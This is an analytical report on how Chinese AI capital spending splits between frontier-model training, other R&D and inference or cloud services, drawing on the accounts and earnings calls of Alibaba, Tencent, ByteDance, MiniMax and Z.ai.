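# How much of China's AI capital spending goes to training frontier models, and how much to inference and cloud services

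## What the spending covers and how it can be divided

China's largest internet companies, its state-owned telecom operators and many of its local governments are spending record amounts on data centers for artificial intelligence (AI). The credit rating agency Moody's expects the country's leading technology companies to invest $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, up from about $65 billion in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). Some of the equipment trains new AI models, and some runs existing models for users. The owners also rent some of it to others. Almost none of them publish this breakdown, so outsiders have to estimate it from evidence such as company accounts, chip purchases and published training runs.

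Most of the interest is in frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the best available at the time. If only a very small share of the spending goes to training them, the record totals are a poor guide to how well Chinese developers can keep up with American ones.

Four of the spenders are hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centers for themselves and for cloud customers. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, develops the Qwen models and had 38.1% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, as cited in Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat and develops the Hy models. ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin and runs the chatbot Doubao. It is not publicly traded, so it publishes far less about its finances than the other three. Baidu runs a search engine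 and develops the Ernie models. The three state telecom operators, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, also build data centers and sell cloud services from them. Local governments, often through companies they own, have invested in "intelligent computing centers", the Chinese term for data centers built for AI.

Several of the best-known Chinese models come instead from specialist developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), Z.ai and MiniMax. Some of them own little hardware. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research and development, according to company disclosures cited in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The capital spending behind its models therefore appears in other companies' accounts.

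### What a model needs computing for

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word or part of one. Training means adjusting the weights. Training runs on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend chips.

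Pre-training comes first. The model goes through trillions of tokens of text and code, predicting each token from the ones before it, and after every batch the software adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. Thousands of accelerators share the work and must exchange results at every step, so they need very fast links to one another.

Post-training turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers give the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts, called rollouts, at a task such as fixing a bug in a program. A checker scores them, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Producing a rollout involves much the same work for the chips as answering a customer's question, and rollouts take up much of the time in reinforcement learning. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026),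 from a team at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, reports that they took more than 70% of the time in tests on two Qwen models, using 16 Nvidia H800 chips and tasks in which the model acts over many turns. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), reports 49% on one workload and 58% on a version with longer chains of reasoning. These are small tests, and the share in a frontier run may well be different.

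Much of the computing used to develop a model goes to work that outsiders never see. Before the final training run, which produces the released model, developers test ideas at smaller scale, generate synthetic training data and train models that they later abandon. All of this computing, including the final run, is called R&D compute. At the three companies Denain and Wu could examine, final runs accounted for between about a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute spending.

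Inference is running a finished model to produce output. One answer takes little compute, but the total grows with the number of users, the length of the answers and the number of steps an AI agent takes to finish a job. Most inference serves users, though developers' own staff also use the models, for example to write code. The distinction between inference and R&D compute is a matter of convention, and the simplest approach is to classify compute by its purpose. Rollouts then count as training, because the model that produces them is unfinished. Generating artificial training data counts as R&D even when a finished model does it, because the data is used to build another model.

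Accelerators also do work that has little to do with frontier models, such as training and inference for the recommendation systems behind feeds and advertisements. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside estimates that Meta divided its chips about evenly between frontier AI and recommendation in mid-2025. Tencent and ByteDance run similar businesses, so presumably a good part of their chips does this work too, but their split may differ from Meta's.

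### Why cloud is not a third slice

Training and inference are kinds of computing work, and either can be sold as a cloud service. Cloud revenue is what outside customers pay for computing, whether they use it to train a model, run one, or run ordinary business software. Customers may rent bare chips or pay per token to use a hosted model, an arrangement known as model-as-a-service.

Chinese cloud companies earn revenue from training models and from fees that businesses pay for post-training and inference, according to Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025). In the September quarter of 2026, Alibaba attributed the growth of its AI revenue partly to AI labs' demand for both training and inference, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. When a lab rents Alibaba's chips to train a model, Alibaba records the payment as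 cloud revenue and need not report it separately as training revenue.

Suppose a company owns 1,000 identical accelerators. It uses 100 for the final training run of its new model, 200 for experiments and 400 to serve its apps. It rents the remaining 300 to another lab, which trains its own model on them.

| What one counts | Accelerators | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's final training run | 100 | 10% |
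| The owner's R&D compute | 100 + 200 | 30% |
| All model development, whoever pays | 100 + 200 + 300 | 60% |
| Inference | 400 | 40% |
| Cloud rental | 300 | 30% |

The share for "training" is 10%, 30% or 60%, depending on what is counted. Adding all model development, inference and cloud rental gives 130%, because the 300 rented chips are counted twice. The 10% figure leaves out the tenant's final runs. If the tenant used all 300 of its chips for a final run, final runs would take up 40% of all the chips. The owner might not know how the tenant was using them.

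Rollouts make training and inference even harder to separate, because they generate text much as a model would for a paying user. If reinforcement learning occupies 40 of the 100 chips in the owner's final run and rollouts take 70% of that effort, the equivalent of 28 chips is generating text. Those 28 would count as inference if chips were sorted by the operations they perform, but as training if they were sorted by purpose.

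The unit matters as well. Denain and Wu measured shares of spending, and they caution that shares of calculations performed would look different. Experiments leave chips waiting between runs, after failed jobs and during debugging, whereas engineers tune a final run to keep the hardware busy. If the 100 chips in the final run worked at 30% of their peak speed and the 200 experimental chips at 15%, both groups would perform the same number of calculations. The final run would then be a third of the owner's R&D compute by cost and half of it by arithmetic. (Those two percentages are utilization in the sense of speed. The word can also mean the share of hours in which a chip is doing anything at all.)

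### Why buying a chip does not settle its use

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that the infrastructure now under construction can both train new generations of models and generate tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). Alibaba similarly describes its Zhenwu chips as suited to everything from training to inference. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware sound versatile, but engineers' accounts largely support their claims.

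DeepSeek has used the same machines for inference and training. In a note from early 2025, reproduced in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, it said that all the machines in its inference system served users during the day, when demand peaked, and that it moved some of them to research and training at night. Its later technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes a scheduler that can interrupt any task on the cluster at any time to make room for a more urgent one. The system saves each token of a rollout as the model produces it, so an interrupted one can resume where it stopped.

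Training and inference were already sharing chips before the current boom. *EasyScale* (2022) describes a production cluster of more than 3,000 GPUs that had previously handled only inference and development. Over one day, training jobs used an average of 459 otherwise idle GPUs. The jobs released GPUs within seconds when user traffic rose and used free ones again within five minutes.

Reinforcement learning makes this lending even easier, because rollouts need far less coordination between chips than pre-training does. *PEARL* (2026) reports that ByteDance's Seed team runs rollouts on spot GPUs, which are spare capacity that the operator can reclaim at short notice, and that the Kimi developers spread theirs onto idle machines. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real user traffic on eight H800s and found that the chips' computing units were busy only 18.9% of the time on average, because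 operators provision enough chips for peak demand. They then ran rollouts and customer requests at the same time on shared chips, which cannot be classed as solely for training or solely for inference.

Chips can't always switch freely between training and serving, and the evidence on chips and clusters depends on these limits. Gao and colleagues note that many organizations keep training and serving in separate clusters, sometimes in different data centers with slow connections between them. Loading a different model onto a chip takes tens of seconds, which is too long when traffic can jump from one second to the next. The type of chip can matter too. The operator that *Aryl* (2022) describes trained mainly on Nvidia V100 chips and served mainly from cheaper T4s, and at most 21% of its training jobs could run on any type of GPU. A tightly linked cluster built for pre-training can usually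 serve users as well, though at greater expense, but small groups of chips spread over many cities cannot do a large pre-training run. Knowing what hardware an owner has can therefore rule out some uses, but it seldom proves which use the owner chose.

The split also depends on when it is measured, because accelerators are bought once and used for several years. A cluster that trains models for one year and serves users for the next three is used for training for a quarter of its working life, but in the first year it would be classified as a training cluster.

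### Capex, leases, rentals and prepayments

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, chips, buildings and land, rather than on running costs such as electricity and wages. It covers more than AI. Tencent's capex includes land-use rights, office campuses and intellectual property as well as data centers, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026). Capex can also rise without a matching rise in AI capacity. Alibaba attributed part of its increase in the June quarter of 2026 to higher prices for chip components and the timing of purchases, and another part to general-purpose processors (CPUs), which it expects customers' AI agents to need.

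A company can also obtain computing without buying the machines. It can lease a data center or servers for years and owe a series of lease payments. It can rent chips by the hour or the month and treat the bill as a running cost. Or it can prepay for computing that arrives later. When a company rents, the capex belongs to the hardware's owner. For this reason, the research group Epoch AI keeps separate counts of chip owners and users. Its *AI Chip Owners* covers who holds the chips, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how it estimates who uses them.

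In the third quarter of 2026, Tencent reported capex of 81.4 billion yuan but paid 65.1 billion yuan in cash for capex, since a company can record an asset and pay for it at different times. It paid another 2.0 billion yuan on leases. It also prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing, a figure that 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI* (2026) derived by comparing Tencent's free cash flow with and without the prepayments. The prepayments were more than half of the cash paid for these three items, but capex excludes them. They are part of operating cash flow, which suggests that they buy the use of machines more than the machines themselves.

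Tencent said the prepayments support upgrades of the Hy models, inference for its office agent WorkBuddy, AI features in its other products and the needs of cloud customers, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). It gave a single sum for these uses, which include all those in the worked example. One quarter is also an unreliable basis for an annual figure. Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, called the prepayments of the second and third quarters abnormally high and said they might partly reverse in some later quarters, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026).

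Adding such sums across companies can count the same machines twice. If one firm prepays a cloud provider and the provider buys servers with the money, the cost of the servers appears in both the customer's prepayment and the provider's capex. Alibaba receives such prepayments from cloud customers, and an increase in them helped its cash flow in the September quarter, according to 东方财富网's *阿里最新财报：云外部收入增长64%* (2026).

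### Counting different chips together

To compare fleets made up of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For example, 1,000 chips with half the H100's speed count as 500 H100e. This method relies on peak speeds from specification sheets, which chips may not reach in practice. The H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, counts as a full H100e because its peak speed is the same, but Denain and Wu assume that developers get less of that speed in practice because its connections are slower. The measure also leaves out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data to and from its memory, which often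 limits inference. Two fleets with the same H100e total may therefore differ considerably in the work they suit.

### The question to answer

More exactly, the question in the title is how the working life of the computing bought with a year of Chinese AI capex is divided among final training runs of frontier models, other R&D and inference. Rented machines are counted by what the tenant does with them. How much of this computing outside customers pay for is a separate question, and paid use overlaps with all three categories. Offices, land for other purposes, and chips used only to rank videos or place advertisements have to be subtracted from the total first.

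Computing that Chinese developers rent abroad needs to be counted separately, because it can be used to train a Chinese frontier model even though a foreign owner paid for the hardware. A lab that trained on rented chips in Malaysia and served its users from Hangzhou could have a large training budget without adding to the training share of Chinese capex.

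## What company accounts and earnings calls show

None of the three listed hyperscalers reports what it spends on training, but the heading under which the money appears in the accounts gives some idea of what the machines are used for.

When a company buys a server for 1 million yuan, the whole price counts as capex that quarter and profit does not change. The company then charges the cost against profit over the server's expected life, as depreciation. Over five years, this comes to 50,000 yuan a quarter. The charge normally goes under cost of revenue if the server works for cloud customers, and under research and development if researchers use it to train models. Profit-and-loss accounts therefore sort computing costs by purpose, but those costs appear gradually after the purchase and are mixed with wages, electricity and other expenses under the same heading.

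The delay matters a lot now because capex is growing so fast. In the June quarter of 2026, Alibaba's capex was 67.7 billion yuan, while the gap between its published measures of profit before and after depreciation was only 11.8 billion. Tencent's capex in the September quarter was 81.4 billion yuan, while depreciation on its property and equipment was 12.0 billion, according to its results announcement, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布* (2026). Most of the cost of the hardware the two companies have bought this year has not yet been deducted from their profits under any expense heading.

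### Alibaba's new segments

Until this year, Alibaba reported its model labs and its Qwen app under "All others", with businesses such as maps, health care and film. In the June quarter it moved them into a new segment, AI Labs and Applications, which also includes QwenWork, an AI agent for office work. A second new segment, AI Cloud and Compute Services, combines the cloud business with T-Head, Alibaba's chip designer. The June figures below come from Alibaba and the September ones from 饶.

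| Billion yuan | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, whole group | 67.7 | 50.5 |
| Cloud segment revenue | 48.4 | 61.0 |
| AI-related products within it | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Cloud segment profit | 5.6 | 8.8 |
| AI labs and applications revenue | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| AI labs and applications loss | 13.9 | 10.5 |

(Profit and loss here are after depreciation but before interest, tax and pay in shares.)

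The labs segment's running costs, calculated by adding its loss to its revenue, were about 14.9 billion yuan in the September quarter and 17.2 billion in the June quarter. Alibaba's recalculated figures for the June quarter of 2025 put them at 6.1 billion, so the cost of developing Qwen models and running Alibaba's own AI apps nearly tripled in a year. Outsiders could not have calculated this from the old segments. Each quarter's total is a rough upper limit on the segment's training spending, since it also includes wages, marketing and inference.

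The limit is loose because Alibaba attributes the growing loss to both more investment in AI capabilities and the Qwen app's higher inference costs, without quantifying either. The segment could report the same results whether it spent nine-tenths or one-tenth of its computing budget on training. The smaller loss in the September quarter is just as hard to interpret, because a big training run may have ended or Alibaba may have spent less on promoting the app.

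The cloud segment's revenue includes sales to other parts of Alibaba, which the company subtracts only when it calculates revenue for the whole group. In the September quarter, the segment's total revenue rose 53% from a year earlier and its revenue from outside customers rose 64%, as Telecompaper's *Alibaba revenue jumps 10% in September quarter on AI cloud growth* (2026) also reports. Total revenue therefore grew by about 21 billion yuan, from about 39.9 billion to 61.0 billion. Unless internal sales fell, outside revenue grew by no more than that, so it was at most about 33 billion yuan a year earlier and 54 billion in the September quarter. This puts internal sales for the quarter at roughly 6 or 7 billion yuan or more. Some of this could be for training Qwen, but the e-commerce business also uses a lot of computing.

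Alibaba classifies most of its cloud revenue as non-AI. AI-related products brought in 29% of the segment's revenue in the September quarter, up from 26% in the June quarter. They brought in nearly 9 billion yuan in the March quarter, according to Yicai Global (2026), so sales doubled in six months. KrASIA's *Has Alibaba’s AI bets started to meet the revenue test?* reports that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects AI-related products to pass half of cloud revenue within about a year.

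Alibaba earned 17.9 billion yuan from AI products, more than the 14.9 billion that its labs and apps cost in total. This weakly suggests that cloud customers use more of Alibaba's AI computing than its own labs and apps do, especially since part of the 14.9 billion went on wages and marketing. The evidence is weak because customers pay market prices, while the labs may get their machines at cost.

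Alibaba sells hardware as well as renting it out, and the machines it sells normally count as the buyer's capex. Its figure for recurring revenue from outside customers, which grew 67%, excludes what it calls compute equipment solutions. Hardware sales could become more common. Yicai Global's *Alibaba Gains on Quarterly Profit Doubling as CEO Sees Clear AI Returns* reports that Wu said Alibaba may build data centers jointly with service providers by selling them T-Head's AI servers.

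### What Alibaba says the money is for

Alibaba's capex in the September quarter was 60% higher than a year earlier. The company again cited component prices, CPUs for agents and the timing of purchases as reasons, and added faster expansion of computing capacity, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

A single quarter's capex figure means little because it depends on purchase timing and hardware prices. Alibaba's capex fell by 17 billion yuan between the June and September quarters, which management attributed to procurement cycles, according to AlphaSense's *Alibaba Group Holding Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the earnings call. Higher prices distort the comparison in the other direction, by raising spending without adding hardware. If hardware cost 25% more than a year earlier, 50.5 billion yuan would buy only what 40.4 billion bought then.

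The CPUs are the only item that Alibaba links to a particular use. An agent that searches files or tests a program needs ordinary processors for those steps, along with accelerators for the model. Alibaba expects its customers to run more agents, which is inference. But developers also need CPUs to train agents, because the rollouts in reinforcement learning use the same kinds of tools. It is unclear how many of the CPUs go to Alibaba's own labs, so they should not all be counted as inference.

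In May 2026, Wu told investors that Alibaba was building "an AI training factory and an inferencing factory", according to Yicai Global. This is about as direct a statement as any of these companies has made that training is a main purpose of the spending. Wu did not say how large either factory would be, and the two may share buildings or chips. Digitimes reports that management named agent orchestration as a third source of demand, alongside training and inference.

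Around the same time, Wu said that almost no card in Alibaba's servers was idle, according to GMT Eight's *Tencent and Alibaba Accelerate AI Spending* (2026). Investors took this as a sign of strong demand, which it probably is. The remark does not show how Alibaba splits its cards between training and inference. It also does not show how much work the cards do, because a card can be in use and still do little, as the test by Gao and colleagues showed.

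The company's long-term plan doesn't provide a split either. Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would invest more than 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. It spent about 120 billion yuan on this infrastructure in the four quarters to September 2025, its chief financial officer, Toby Xu, said in that quarter's results. Group capital spending was 118 billion yuan in just the two quarters to September 2026.

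In May 2026, Wu said that the investment would far exceed 380 billion yuan over the next five years, Yicai Global reported. The longer period makes the new promise harder to compare with the original plan, which averaged about 127 billion yuan a year. Keeping up that rate for five years would take more than 630 billion. At the pace of the last two quarters, Alibaba would spend 380 billion in about 19 months. Then in November, Wu said that Alibaba might lower its long-term computing targets because policies on computing were changing around the world.

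Wu's financial targets are more informative. He has said that investment in AI computing should pay for itself within three years, and he has kept his goal of more than $100 billion in outside cloud revenue by 2030, with a 20% profit margin, according to 饶. He also expects Alibaba's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028, after the heaviest period of investment. Alibaba would probably struggle to meet these goals if it used most of the new machines to train its own models, because that work earns nothing until the models sell. But renting machines to other labs for training could bring in money just as well as inference, so the goals limit Alibaba's own training more than they limit training in general.

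### Tencent's capex and its prepayments

Tencent's capex has grown faster than Alibaba's. It was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third, more than six times as much as a year earlier. These figures exclude its prepayments for computing.

| Item, third quarter of 2026 | Billion yuan | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | 81.4 | Additions to long-lived assets, whenever Tencent pays for them |
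| Cash paid for capex | 65.1 | Investing cash flow |
| Prepayments for computing | about 86 | Operating cash flow |
| Lease payments | 2.0 | Financing cash flow |

The prepayments turned Tencent's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for long-lived assets, from 16.9 billion yuan to minus 69.1 billion, 钛媒体 reports. Tencent's operations brought in 2.6 billion yuan of cash in the quarter, and would have brought in almost 89 billion without the prepayments.

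Companies account for prepaid computing differently from servers they buy. The prepayment normally stays on the balance sheet as an asset until Tencent uses the computing, and then becomes a running cost. If Tencent prepaid in September for computing that it will use to train a model next spring, the cost would appear under research and development next spring. An estimate based on Tencent's capex would exclude the cost of that training run.

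Cash paid for capex and the prepayments totaled about 151 billion yuan, nearly three-quarters of the quarter's revenue. This spending helped turn net cash of 58.2 billion yuan at the end of June into net debt of 13.7 billion at the end of September, according to *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (郑, 2026). Yicai Global reports that Tencent has now secured long-term contracts and that its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expects the prepayments to decline. The contracts are another sign that much of this money goes to other owners of data centers.

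In its results announcement, Tencent lists upgrading the Hy models first among the uses for the prepayments, but the list isn't ranked by cost. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, told investors that the infrastructure was mainly for launching AI-native businesses.

### The cost of AI in Tencent's profits

Tencent's adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan. Its new AI products reduced that profit by 15.2 billion, from 83.3 billion. Based on the growth rates that the same announcement gives for profit without these products, the reduction was about 10 billion yuan in the second quarter and between 4 and 5 billion a year earlier.

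Tencent defines the new AI products as mainly the Hy model, WorkBuddy, the chatbot Yuanbao, the coding assistant CodeBuddy and Xiaowei, an assistant it is testing in WeChat. This combines the model and the apps, much as Alibaba's labs segment does. The 15.2 billion yuan covers training Hy, inference for the apps' users and advertising to attract them. The figure is net of what the products earned, so the total costs must be higher by that amount.

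Research and development spending is a somewhat better guide to spending on training. Tencent includes it in general and administrative expenses, which were 44.1 billion yuan, and reports that the rest of those expenses came to 11.7 billion. Research and development therefore cost about 32.4 billion yuan, roughly 9.6 billion more than a year earlier. Tencent attributes the growth to upgrading the Hy models, AI projects in WeChat and AI features in its other products. Cost of revenue, which normally includes computing for paying customers, rose by 7.4 billion yuan over the same period.

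The research line grew by more, even though Tencent's managers often talk about products and tokens. Developing models and AI features was clearly a large part of Tencent's new AI costs. It is less clear how much of the 9.6 billion yuan went to computing, since AI researchers are expensive and engineers who add AI to a game or a payment service also count as research staff. Tencent may also record some of the inference for free or experimental products under research and development.

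Advertising is a third use of computing. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 19%, partly because AI got better at choosing which advertisements and videos to show. Yet the gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, fell from 57% to 52%. Tencent attributes the fall to the running costs of AI and the cost of content for its short-drama service. If the margin had stayed at 57%, gross profit from advertising would have been about 1.8 billion yuan higher, so AI accounts for at most that much of the shortfall. The full cost of AI in advertising is probably higher, because the business was already using AI a year ago.

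Tencent publishes the growth rate of its cloud revenue, which was 35% in the third quarter, but not the amount in yuan. It attributes the faster growth partly to WorkBuddy and partly to its decision to allocate more computing to model-as-a-service and GPU rental, but gives no figure for either. The explanation confirms that Tencent's management chooses to move computing between internal and external uses. When accelerators are scarce, cloud revenue can rise without new capex if the company takes chips away from its own teams, and can fall behind capex if it does the reverse.

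### Baidu and ByteDance

Baidu spends much less than the other three, and its accounts are useful here mainly as evidence of how long hardware stays in use. In the September quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote down the value of its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan because some of its infrastructure no longer met current standards of computing efficiency. Subscription revenue from its AI accelerators more than doubled in the same quarter. Old equipment can evidently lose its value early even when demand for new chips is strong. If chips bought for training become obsolete before they have spent several years on inference, training takes up a larger share of their working life than the owner planned.

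Information about ByteDance's spending comes from the press and analysts. The first reports put its 2026 capex budget at about 160 billion yuan, or $23 billion. By May the figure was more than 200 billion yuan, 25% above the initial plan, an increase GMT Eight attributed to more expensive memory chips. That article says ByteDance announced the figure, whereas other coverage attributes it to unnamed sources. Later press reports put the budget as high as $70 billion, about three times the first figure.

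These reports can't all describe the same plan, and they may not all count the same things. Some may include spending outside China or commitments that run beyond 2026. The increase in May seems to have come largely from higher prices, so it would have added few machines. A jump to $70 billion would be far too large for memory prices alone to explain. If that figure is accurate, ByteDance, which discloses the least, also spends the most, and any estimate for China as a whole depends heavily on how it uses its chips.

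The press has also reported a $29.6 billion loan to ByteDance. A loan is a source of money rather than spending, so it shouldn't be added to the capex budget. It may pay for servers the budget already includes.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches chips and data centers, found that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity and leases most of it. In a typical lease, the landlord pays for the building, power supply and cooling, and the tenant brings its own servers. Much of the money behind ByteDance's computing would therefore appear as capex of data-center companies that develop no models. ByteDance's share of AI computing may also differ from its share of data-center capacity, because some of the space holds the ordinary servers that store and deliver Douyin's videos.

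### Whether cloud revenue shows that the spending is commercial

Many investors conclude from these figures that companies are spending mainly to sell computing. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew 64%, its AI product sales doubled in six months, and its cloud margin rose while it was adding capacity. The company says it is investing to meet customer demand. These investors reason that if customers are paying for the new machines, the machines can't be there mainly to train Alibaba's models.

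To recover the 67.7 billion yuan it invested in the June quarter within three years, Alibaba would need to earn about 5.6 billion yuan a quarter from that investment after running costs. Its quarterly revenue from AI products rose by 5.5 billion yuan between the June and September quarters, before running costs. Growth of this size could pay for a large part of one quarter's capex, though probably not all of it.

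The comparison is shaky because it matches one quarter's purchases with the next quarter's sales, and it takes time to install servers and find customers for them. The new revenue may come from machines Alibaba bought in 2025, and those it bought in June may not bring in any revenue until 2027. Some of the growth could also come from higher prices, equipment sales or chips that Alibaba previously used itself.

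Even if outside customers paid for every new machine, that would not show whether the machines were used for training or inference. *阿里最新财报* (陈, 2026) reports that Alibaba names as customers AI labs that train and run models on its cloud, along with companies in industries such as cars and finance. "AI labs" most likely refers to outside developers, although Alibaba uses nearly the same words for its own segment. If several of these customers are training frontier models, some of Alibaba's cloud revenue may come from frontier training. The commercial argument therefore limits only how much of its computing Alibaba could be using for its own models, not how much trains models for others.

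The gap between capex and cloud revenue includes spending on inference, unfinished data centers and chips not yet installed, as well as training, so it doesn't prove that the excess goes into training, as some people argue. Alibaba's capex in the September quarter was nearly three times its revenue from AI products, but any growing business that pays for machines up front will have such a gap. Much inference also earns no cloud revenue from outside customers. When someone asks the free Qwen app a question, Alibaba bears the cost and may earn nothing, or may earn something later from a purchase on its shopping site. Tencent's advertising system runs models all day and earns its money from advertisers.

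The chip shortage complicates both arguments. Alibaba's managers expect demand for computing to exceed supply for several years, according to AlphaSense, and Wu gave a range of 30% to 45% for next year's cloud growth, citing uncertain supplies and new export rules. While chips are this scarce, a company gives up rental income on every accelerator it keeps for its own researchers. Managers therefore have a reason to limit their own training, and the training they keep is a fairly deliberate choice.

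### How tight a limit the accounts set

A company's total research and development expense is a rough upper limit on its spending on R&D compute, since most of that spending should appear there. Tencent reported 32.4 billion yuan in the September quarter. Alibaba, which calls the equivalent line product development, reported 22.5 billion yuan in the June quarter, 7.5 billion more than a year before. It attributes the increase to technology infrastructure and research staff.

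These ceilings are too high to be of much use. Each is roughly two or three times the company's depreciation in the same quarter, which was 11.8 billion yuan at Alibaba and 12.0 billion at Tencent. Even if every server the two companies owned had spent the quarter training models, the research totals would have been large enough to include all the depreciation. Both companies also run large cloud and consumer businesses on those servers, so this did not happen, but the research totals alone could not rule it out.

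Alibaba's labs segment gives a lower ceiling, 14.9 billion yuan in the September quarter. If, for example, wages, marketing and other costs took 5 billion yuan of that and inference for the Qwen app and QwenWork took another 5 billion, about 4.9 billion would be left for R&D compute. If inference took 8 billion instead, only 1.9 billion would be left. Both splits fit everything Alibaba has published. A count of the tokens the apps process, together with a cost per token, would narrow the range considerably.

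Dividing either version by the quarter's capex would not give a training share, because the labs' costs in September come from machines that Alibaba bought over several years or rented, while the capex pays for machines that will work until about 2030. If Alibaba bought four times as much hardware this year as it did three years ago, its current costs mostly reflect how it used a much smaller fleet. The new machines may or may not be used the same way, but Wu's goals for cloud revenue suggest that a larger share of them will serve customers.

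## What AI developers disclose about research, training and serving costs

MiniMax and Z.ai publish much of the breakdown that Alibaba and Tencent leave out. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their listing documents itemize several years of computing costs. Both rent most of the chips they use, so most of their computing costs appear in their accounts without the delay that depreciation causes at Alibaba and Tencent.

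### Where the computing costs appear

MiniMax records cloud services for training under research and development, and cloud services for inference under cost of sales. According to MiniMax's draft listing document (2025), the training item covers experiments with model designs, large-scale evaluation and early prototypes as well as training itself. It therefore measures R&D compute as a whole. The inference item covers the computing used to serve users of MiniMax's apps and businesses on its developer platform.

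The inference item appears to include the cost of serving free users, since its definition doesn't distinguish them from paying users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, and only a small minority paid. MiniMax also shifts computing between training and inference as demand changes, so the two totals depend on how it measures the use of shared machines.

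Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, spent 1.15 billion yuan of its 1.60 billion yuan in research and development expenses on "computing service fees" to outside suppliers in the first half of 2025, according to GF Securities' *深耕 AI 大模型领域，各场景落地拓展业务边界* (2026). Z.ai records the cost of computing used to serve cloud customers under cost of revenue.

Neither company's accounts cover all the inference done with its models. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned 85% of its revenue from models installed on customers' own hardware, and those customers paid to run them. Both companies also release model weights for anyone to download. When another cloud company hosts one of these models, the inference cost appears in that company's accounts.

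### What the 2026 interim reports add

The companies' reports for the first half of 2026 are less detailed than their listing documents. Neither report lists R&D compute separately, but both list total staff pay, the other large part of research spending in 2025. Subtracting all staff pay from R&D expenses gives a rough estimate of R&D compute.

Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development expenses of 2.13 billion yuan and total pay of 0.48 billion. Subtracting pay from research and development expenses leaves 1.65 billion yuan. The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves 1.10 billion yuan, close to the 1.15 billion in computing fees that GF Securities reports. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports research and development expenses of $296.9 million and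 total pay of $68.9 million, a difference of $228 million. MiniMax attributes the growth in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training.

The cost of serving customers also has to be calculated. Z.ai's cloud business had revenue of 825 million yuan and a gross profit of 203 million, so its direct costs were 622 million. MiniMax's cost of sales was $95.8 million. If inference was 93% of that, as it was in 2025, it cost about $89 million.

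| Company and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Serving as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, 2023 | $47.2 million | $4.1 million | 8% |
| MiniMax, 2024 | $140.6 million | $26.0 million | 16% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142.4 million | $38.0 million | 21% |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | about $228 million | about $89 million | about 28% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 1.15 billion yuan | about 0.03 billion yuan | about 2% |
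| Z.ai, first half of 2026 | about 1.65 billion yuan | about 0.62 billion yuan | about 27% |

Another of Z.ai's figures supports the estimate for 2026. The company reports that its cloud platform's revenue per yuan spent on computing, including training and inference, increased by about 14 times in a year. Cloud revenue grew 28-fold over the same period, so total spending on computing must have roughly doubled, from just under 1.2 billion yuan to between 2.2 and 2.4 billion. The range allows for "increased by 14 times" to mean that the ratio rose to either 14 or 15 times its earlier level. The two estimates in the table add up to 2.27 billion, which is within this range.

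Inference is growing faster than R&D compute at both companies, but it is still the smaller expense. Z.ai's cost of serving cloud customers rose about 21-fold in a year, while its R&D compute rose by roughly 40%. Z.ai also reports that the number of tokens its platform handled rose more than 40-fold between the start of 2026 and the end of August, while the cost per token fell by 80%, which implies that its serving bill rose about eightfold.

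MiniMax has increased its research spending as inference has grown. It spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026), and more than that in the first half of 2026.

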